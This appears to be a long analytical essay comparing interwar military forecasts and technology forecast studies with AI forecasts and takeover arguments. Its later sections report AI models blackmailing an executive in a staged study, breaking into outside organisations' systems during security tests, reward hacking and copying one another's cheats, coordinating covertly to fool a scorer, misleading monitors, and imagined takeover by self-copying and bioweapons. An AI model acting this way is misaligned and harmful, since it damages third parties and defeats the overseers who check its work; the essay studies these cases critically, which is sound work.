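In 1972 Albright, an American air force officer, compared the reasoning of the air enthusiasts, who expected a single weapon to decide the next war, with that of "generalist" reformers such as Seeckt, Fuller and Liddell Hart, who asked how several new weapons might restore movement to the battlefield. He thought the generalists had reasoned better.

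Albright thought the airmen seldom asked how long progress would take, even though governments were cutting their budgets and most armies distrusted new ideas. They also expected technology to solve every problem of attack but none of the problems of defence. Albright saw no reason why science should help only one side. The bombing accuracy Douhet assumed required huge improvements in bomb sights and crew training, and improvements on that scale might equally have helped air defences.

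The generalists expected slower change, partly because they started from principles of war much older than the aeroplane. They also allowed for people resisting change. Fuller had seen one staff after another hold up his plan for 1919 before the Allied commander approved it. And because the generalists did not believe civilisation was about to end, they felt less need to assume that everything would happen at once.

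This agrees with the table on the importance of countermeasures, but Albright also wrote knowing who had won. He says the real difference between the French and German armies was in their attitudes towards the future and had little to do with size or equipment. Conetta's account of French trials, French budgets and German luck makes that hard to accept.

Kuo's evidence also makes it harder to treat Fuller and Liddell Hart as moderates. Albright relies on passages in which they wanted mobile artillery and mechanised infantry to support the tanks, while Kuo relies on passages in which the tanks do nearly everything. Both readings are fair, so a judge can find support for either a favourable or an unfavourable view of Fuller. Albright wrote that a study of one period could not establish general rules, and hoped others would repeat the exercise for different periods.

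The men he admired also made some very bad forecasts. Seeckt saw that the next war would be one of movement, but he still believed in horse cavalry and seems to have had little confidence in the tank. Hector Bywater's analysis of a future Pacific war was unusually perceptive, but he predicted that Japan would not become one of the "leading Air Powers of the world", partly because its weather made flying difficult. Fuller proposed to "harmonize" the virtues of the tank, the submarine and the aeroplane, ideally in a submersible battleship that could fly and move over land, though he admitted that it would be a "worthless monstrosity" if built at the time.

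Fuller knew from his wartime staff work how slowly orders and reserves moved behind a front. That knowledge supported his correct forecast that fast tanks could paralyse an army, but it didn't help him predict how Londoners would behave under bombardment, which he got wrong. A good forecast is therefore a reason to trust its author's next one only if both depend on the same knowledge.

### Larger samples

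Some researchers have scored long lists of forecasts instead of picking individual anecdotes. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, all published between 1991 and 2000. The sources ranged from a think-tank report to a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each prediction had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

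This is an impressive record, though several of their choices probably raised the score. They left out predictions that were too vague to judge and works that gave no specific details. They counted a technology as available if any country had qualified it in tests, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Their list also includes contradictory predictions. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that no such gun would be available on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was almost certain to be right. They also had no way to count important technologies that none of their sources had predicted, which they call a profound limitation.

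An earlier list did much worse. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (not the Albright of the 1972 study) later asked eight experts to rate them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

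Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions on their list. This might mean only that they thought 90 to 95 of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser rejects that reading because they also gave a second list of innovations, which they called "less likely" and put at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83%, so they should have thought everything on the main list was likelier than that. On this interpretation they were extremely overconfident. Many of their other statements were so hedged that it is hard to be certain what they believed.

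Measured accuracy can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the forecasters. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a prediction made in 1996 for 2020 would have to come true between about 2013 and 2027. If the predicted technology arrived in 2010, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

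Measured accuracy also depends on who does the grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, checked the list behind a popular article that repeated this claim and found that 7% had come true.

Luu's essay comes closest to addressing which kinds of reasoning work. He graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that most did very badly. They tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and seldom examined their past mistakes. People with deep knowledge of a field did better, including the early leaders of Microsoft. Luu acknowledges that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so this part of his comparison has the same selection problem as the interwar table. One of these forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100% largely by betting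 against other people's rash predictions, so his score may reflect how easy the bets were more than his foresight.

Karnofsky (2022) is more favourable in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He chose three writers famous for their science fiction, to avoid selecting people for their accuracy, and asked a research firm to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky calls this mediocre but far from hopeless, and thinks careful forecasts about AI should do better than the casual remarks of novelists. He had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want a favourable answer. He admits there is no benchmark for how hard the predictions were, and that others might interpret the same results differently.

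Long-running trends may explain why information technology is easier to forecast. Richard Albright suggested that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications did well because capabilities in those fields were already rising steadily, and costs falling, in 1967. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott 2019) argues that weapons follow trends too. Kott measured how much energy a weapon can direct at a target relative to its weight, and found that this rose fairly regularly from medieval archers to modern tanks. It doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that.

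Forecasts from such a curve can fail when the pace changes, as it did in the 1830s. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 1835 to 1900 would have expected the figure to roughly double, while the new trend implies a twentyfold increase. A long series of measurements is a much better basis for a forecast than sixteen air raids, but it doesn't show when the trend will next change.

None of these studies can establish which habits cause accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for records of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge. Few stated how confident the forecaster was, which matters because someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50% sure but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Even where one method clearly beat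 another, the design of the studies could seldom show why. An experiment would have to assign forecasters to different methods at random and then wait a decade or more for the results.

### Predicting a machine and predicting its effects

In most of these larger samples, forecasts are scored on whether a technology appears. Kott and Perconti excluded a technology's effects in war because those also depend on politics and on whether a war happens. They write that technology and military-political events "deserve to be forecasted separately".

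If forecasts were judged only on whether the predicted capability arrived, many interwar forecasts that failed badly would count as successes. Engineers did build bombers that carried two tons and fast tanks that ran reliably, and asdic did find submarines underwater. The mistakes came later in the reasoning, when Douhet predicted what civilians would do, the tank enthusiasts predicted what anti-tank gunners would do, and the naval staff predicted what submarine captains would do.

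A score of 0.87 for information technologies is therefore some reason to take seriously a well-supported forecast that a certain kind of AI system will exist, but it does not support forecasts of how governments, companies or the systems themselves will then behave. The same limit applies to reassuring forecasts. An engineer may correctly predict that developers will have a working tool for detecting misalignment, just as British officers correctly predicted that their escorts would have asdic, and still be wrong about how much protection the tool will give.

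## Arguments about AI that have already met evidence

Forecasters have predicted what AI systems would be able to do by certain dates, and many of those dates have passed, so we can score the capability step of the takeover argument much like an interwar forecast. Since 2025, AI systems have also cheated, threatened people and broken into other organisations' computers, sometimes in staged experiments and sometimes by accident in the real world. We can examine whether they did so for the reasons that writers gave before such systems existed.

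### What forecasters expected AI to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted events bearing on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known.

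Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Three questions were about standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

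All four surprises came from the same advance in language models, so they were not separate. The experts may also have done better only because specialists expect fast progress in their own subject, and AI did progress fast. On climate technology, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but there they were further from the truth. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

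A later survey, conducted around the beginning of 2025, asked 421 people how far AI would advance by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, reports that three-quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They are therefore a reasonable sample of worried forecasters.

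| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
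| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores fairly well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. As in the interwar cases, predicting the machine was easier than predicting its effects. People who expected AI to surpass humans at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

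Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors took the same risk as Mitchell in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that attached dates to its predictions. Their account of how AI might take over concerns later steps, but they have already graded their predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the software test by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, and its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

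The group graded its own forecasts, which is a reason to be wary, but it chose a less flattering method than it might have. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so it averaged by category. Counting every prediction equally would have given a higher figure, 75%. The group also disclosed an error in a graph it had originally published. Progress on long coding tasks was about on pace with the intended forecast but only two-thirds as fast as the faulty graph showed.

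The *AI 2027* team lengthened its timelines during 2025, then shortened them by about a year and a half in April 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says one reason was that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, which is an eightfold increase in a year instead of about four and a half times. Revising the forecast was the right response to new data, but a timing forecast that moves this much in a few months is not very reliable. *AI 2027* originally got the direction of progress in 2025 right but somewhat overestimated its speed. It also predicted that by the end of 2026 there would be a leading company with $55 billion in annual revenue and AI that makes research on AI software go 1.9 times as fast.

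Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". The forecast is impressive, but magazines interview people whose forecasts came true, so this example has the same selection problem as the stories about Szilard and Fermi.

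### What the early arguments predicted

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of these would help it win. This was an early statement of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and warned that a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to succeed.

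AI systems have now broken into other machines. What happens next depends partly on whether they did it for Omohundro's reason. If developers accidentally taught the systems to do this, better training should stop it. If instrumental convergence is responsible, the behaviour should keep returning whenever a capable system has a goal that a break-in would serve. The evidence would favour Omohundro's explanation if systems with different goals all broke into machines, stopped when it no longer helped them, and had not been rewarded for it in training.

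*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closest to testing this directly. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a control version, the researchers removed the threat of replacement and told the model that the company shared its goals, and no model blackmailed anyone.

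This supports Omohundro, since the models resorted to blackmail only when they had something to gain. But the researchers had deliberately closed off most other options and left evidence of the affair where the model would find it. Language models have also learned from many stories in which a character finds such a secret and uses it. A model that was only continuing the story would have behaved much like one that was trying to survive. The control doesn't distinguish between the two, because removing the threat also removes the character's motive for blackmail.

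### Break-ins during security tests

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis. In every exercise the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

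In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a phone number, the model tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

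Omohundro's reasoning explains this chain fairly well, because the model sought money and access as means to an unrelated end. But it sought the money to pay for a phone number and did not try to get more. In all four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did almost the opposite of the chess robot. It tried to abort its task when it could no longer reach the target, tried seven more times later, and broke into other organisations' systems when it was unable to stop.

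Mythos 5 also kept stating in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers edited the evidence it saw and reran it from points in the record. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single outputs without the history. So the model could interpret the evidence, but during the task it leaned towards whichever interpretation let it carry on. Omohundro expected advanced systems to want to be rational, since false beliefs lead to bad decisions, but Mythos 5's reasoning looks more like that of a person who has already decided what to do.

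The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it stopped in only about one in twenty of the runs researchers restarted from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise.

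Anthropic could not find a single cause, but training clearly made a difference. When its researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The researchers also built a simple imitation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat repeated it in 38% of runs.

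This favours the view that systems learn such behaviour from flawed training tasks. A defender of Omohundro can fairly reply that he predicted trouble only if designers took no precautions, and that training a model to accept failure is a precaution. Both explanations could also apply. Training could make a system determined to finish its task, and means-end reasoning could then lead it to other people's computers.

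The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to blame on one model's poor judgement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a security test. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents collaborating before the attack. Cooperation and unauthorised access both appear in arguments for AI takeover, but these agents were trying to get a better score on the test.

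Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing is also limited, because it leaves out an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that deception was a prominent part of that evaluation.

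### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Break-ins are rare, but agents cheat often enough for researchers to measure it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the checks on its work without doing the job. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

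OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that uncertainty can't explain the nearly eightyfold gap between the best and worst models.

A gap this large is evidence against the idea that models cheat simply because they pursue goals competently. If that were true, newer and more capable models should cheat more, but some of the newest models here cheated least. However, a more capable model might also be better at recognising a test. The UK institute got worse results on security tasks, where all five leading models it tested cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).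 A single rate of cheating can't describe a model's behaviour in every setting.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer had rejected the earlier cheat, with 34% of agents then cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

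Imitation can spread a cheat through agents that have no particular reason to seek power. This makes it different from instrumental convergence, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made it central to the argument. It may be just as worrying for anyone relying on many AI systems to check one another, because the checkers could copy the fault they are meant to find.

Complaints from users give a broader but much less reliable picture. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI system sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% describe overeagerness, where the agent did more than the user wanted. Only 0.7% involve an agent modifying itself, and 0.4% involve a hidden backdoor. These low figures are only mildly reassuring, because users notice deleted files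 more easily than hidden backdoors.

### Where the early picture fits badly

Early writers mostly imagined a system that pursued one fixed goal, written down in advance, with perfect consistency. Bostrom gave the example of a machine told to make people smile, which paralyses their faces into permanent grins. In popular retellings, this became a warning that machines would take orders too literally. But language models learn what people usually mean from ordinary text, long before anyone trains them to pursue extended tasks, and they rarely misunderstand a request in this way.

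Bostrom's argument was stronger than the popular one, because he thought a system might understand what people meant and not care. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic flagged roughly 2% to 3% of episodes in the training runs of Mythos 5 for mild forms of biased reasoning. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model justified its choice on the grounds that the tests would not check. In one, its reasoning described force-quitting a program as technically a violation, but it did so anyway because only the final file would count.

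Omohundro was further off about cheating. He expected a rational system to protect its measure of success from being faked, since a chess robot whose goal is to win gains nothing by altering the scoreboard. Today's systems fake their scores fairly often. One could defend his view by supposing that their goal is a high score rather than success at the task, but then the theory would fit either behaviour and could not have predicted which would occur.

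### Evaluations as tests

In good peacetime tests, the opponent could win, people could report embarrassing results, and conditions resembled real use in the respects that mattered. AI evaluations do best on reporting embarrassing results. Anthropic, for example, has been more forthcoming than anyone at the US Navy's torpedo department was. It reported that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain safety training, partly because employees found it more usable, and called this a mistake.

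The company's first explanation was still too favorable to its own product. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records and its staff. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

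The hunters in asdic trials had the advantage of knowing that a submarine was there. In AI evaluations, the advantage may lie with the model being tested, because it may realise that it is in a test. Researchers cannot simply correct for this, because it has shifted results in both directions. In the blackmail experiment of 2025, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real and in under 7% when it stated that it was a test. In the simulated break-ins of 2026, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they stated that the environment was fake. A high rate of harm in a simulation might mean that the model would also do harm in reality, or only that it had correctly recognised that nobody could be hurt.

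Realism is the hardest requirement to meet. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules, which is roughly what the accident produced. It searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. This low count is less reassuring than it looks beside the 82%, because most of the records gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, whereas the simulation created the opportunity every time and used another AI to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure measures how often a capable agent in ordinary use would behave badly when it runs into an impossible task, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise.

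Tests of the safeguards also gave mixed results. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its attack. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of them. Reading that reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors built after the incidents catch such behaviour reliably, but their designers knew what to look for.

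### Biology and persuasion

The evidence on some forecasts is mixed. Writers worried about AI have long expected it to help untrained people make biological weapons. In early 2025, the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this danger from medium to high within the year, and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of the risk. But the rating is a company's judgement of what its model might make possible, and a laboratory trial gave a different impression.

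*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone through tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

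With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its result is compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), though that gap could be chance. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, failures that did not show up in their excellent scores on written tests.

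So the forecast was right that AI models would contain a great deal of biological knowledge, but premature about what novices could do with it in mid-2025. The trial covers models now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues did not test trained biologists. But unlike in most AI evaluations, the researchers assigned people at random, registered their main measure in advance, and used assessors who did not know who had used AI.

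Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Writers who expected superhuman persuasion can count this as a correct forecast, and the donations show that the AI affected behaviour as well as stated opinions.

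Covert influence worked much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. People may have met few of the arguments if the policy seldom came up, and an AI system with more freedom might raise it more often. Still, forecasters who inferred from AI's ability to persuade that it could secretly steer a population assumed that covert persuasion would also work, and the evidence so far is against that assumption.

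### Does being right early count?

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, makes the case for trusting the people who had worried about AI the longest. He recalls a 2015 conference where much of the talk was about dangerous AI. He wrote an article complaining that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was getting distracted by a technology that did not exist. He now thinks this was plainly wrong. Some of the people he met at the conference went on to do influential work at AI companies and safety groups.

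He gives two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, but they turned out to be poor forecasters or had little reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination, and here such arguments worked "shockingly well". Luu had earlier found futurists generally wrong, but he avoided that error by following a simple rule. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he writes that people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably mistaken.

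Matthews also cites recent forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two of the analysts he trusts, came third and fourteenth among the 421 people in the survey about 2025. Their ranking is better evidence than an anecdote because everyone answered the same questions before the results were known. But most of the people they beat came from much the same community of people worried about AI, so it is weak evidence of how that community compares with its critics.

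The rest calls for caution. The conference where Matthews met the people who later became famous attracted believers, and he admits he doesn't remember everyone he met. He now works for a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. His claim is also narrower than his title. He credits these people with taking seriously the possibility that AI would be hugely important, but he doesn't say they agreed on how dangerous it is. He still doubts predictions such as economic growth of 30% a year.

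The usual reply is that success on the early steps does not prove the later ones. Douhet's record supports this, and so does the 2022 tournament, where participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with their beliefs about long-term risk from AI or any other source. This also means sceptics cannot claim to be the better forecasters.

But when an early step happens, the whole chain becomes more likely. Suppose someone in 2015 thought there was a 10% chance that AI would come to surpass people at the skills that bring power, and a 20% chance that the other four steps would follow if it did. The chance of the whole chain was then 2%. If AI reaches that level, the chance rises to 20%, even though this person has learned nothing new about the later steps. Someone who also started at 10% but put the later steps at one in a thousand would go from one in ten thousand to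 one in a thousand, and could remain fairly calm. These two people disagree about what a very capable, misaligned system could do and whether people would stop it.

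## The untested steps from a misaligned system to catastrophe

Three well-known accounts of AI takeover describe what a very capable, misaligned system might do and why people might fail to stop it. One is a philosopher's report that gives each step a probability, another is a popular book that treats the outcome as nearly certain, and the third is a story that gives dates for its events.

### Three accounts of takeover

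*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful version of the argument. Carlsmith considers systems that make plans, outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power, and understand how power over people would help their plans. He thinks companies and governments will probably want such systems once they can build them. A system that never seeks power in unintended ways may be much harder to build than one that does but still looks good enough to deploy. Some of the deployed systems might then do enormous damage in pursuit of power, and people might fail to contain them.

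Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers would grow a superintelligence (an AI better than humanity at nearly every mental task) by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, so they would neither choose what it ends up wanting nor know how to read it. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people went on to invent contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence's wants to be just as loosely related to its training, and they think few of the things it might want would go best with humans still around. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they say one can be sure that the best chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. As an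 illustration, they describe a fictional system called Sable that copies itself out of its developer's computers, obtains money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered virus.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Researchers then discover that Agent-4 has lied about work that might have exposed it, and the news leaks. A Chinese project is only a few months behind, and company leaders and defence officials have to decide whether to return to a weaker model.

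AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, the government spreads the AI through the military and policymaking, and the AI oversees the building of a robot workforce. Once it has enough robots, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers join the project, OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can follow, and they catch the misalignment. A small committee of company leaders and officials then controls a superintelligence, which AI 2027 presents as a separate danger.

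| Step | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027*, race ending | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI plans, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | Someone builds a superintelligence | AI automates AI research, then surpasses people at everything | In part |
| Delivery | Misaligned systems look attractive enough to deploy | Training produces wants that nobody chose, and the system escapes | A deceptive system spreads through the government | In part |
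| Direct effect | Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | The system gains money, helpers and laboratories | AI steers policy and runs a robot economy | Only on a tiny scale |
| Response | Warnings and corrections fall short | People cannot outwit it | Leaders keep racing, and critics lose their influence | No |
| Outcome | Humanity permanently loses power | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | No |

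Evidence is accumulating fastest for the first row. The AI Futures Project raised its estimate of measured progress in July 2026 from 65% to about 75% of the pace in its scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario, though overall progress is behind it. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down.

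AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers and cooperated covertly, both small examples of the third step. But no AI system has kept money, computers or influence against a determined effort to take them away, so nobody has seen how governments respond to one that does. The closest case may be from 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled them for every customer within hours. This is good evidence that a developer can shut off a leading model quickly, but neither the company nor the models resisted.

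Some people expect the last two steps to be tested soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Christiano is taking a risk like Mitchell's, although he says that a takeover could happen in that time, not that it will.

### Carlsmith's sum

Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. All the premises refer to the period up to 2070.

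| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
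| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

In May 2022 he raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. Higher expectations of AI's capabilities alone could explain a change of about that size. If the first two premises are certain, the other four give 9.9% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). A reader in late 2026 could reasonably treat the first two as nearly certain, because AI already beats experts at some of the tasks he had in mind, such as persuasion, and companies are competing to build agents.

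Premises 4 and 5 depend most on how people respond. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave and people correct them. He thought premise 5 might fail because the world could still respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. The next table changes only the probabilities of these two premises. The "good" and "poor" rows are illustrations and are not based on evidence.

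| Human response | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total with his other figures | Total if premises 1 and 2 are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| As he estimated | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Poor | 90% | 80% | 14% | 27% |

The total changes 24-fold between the good and poor responses, although the technology is the same in both. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

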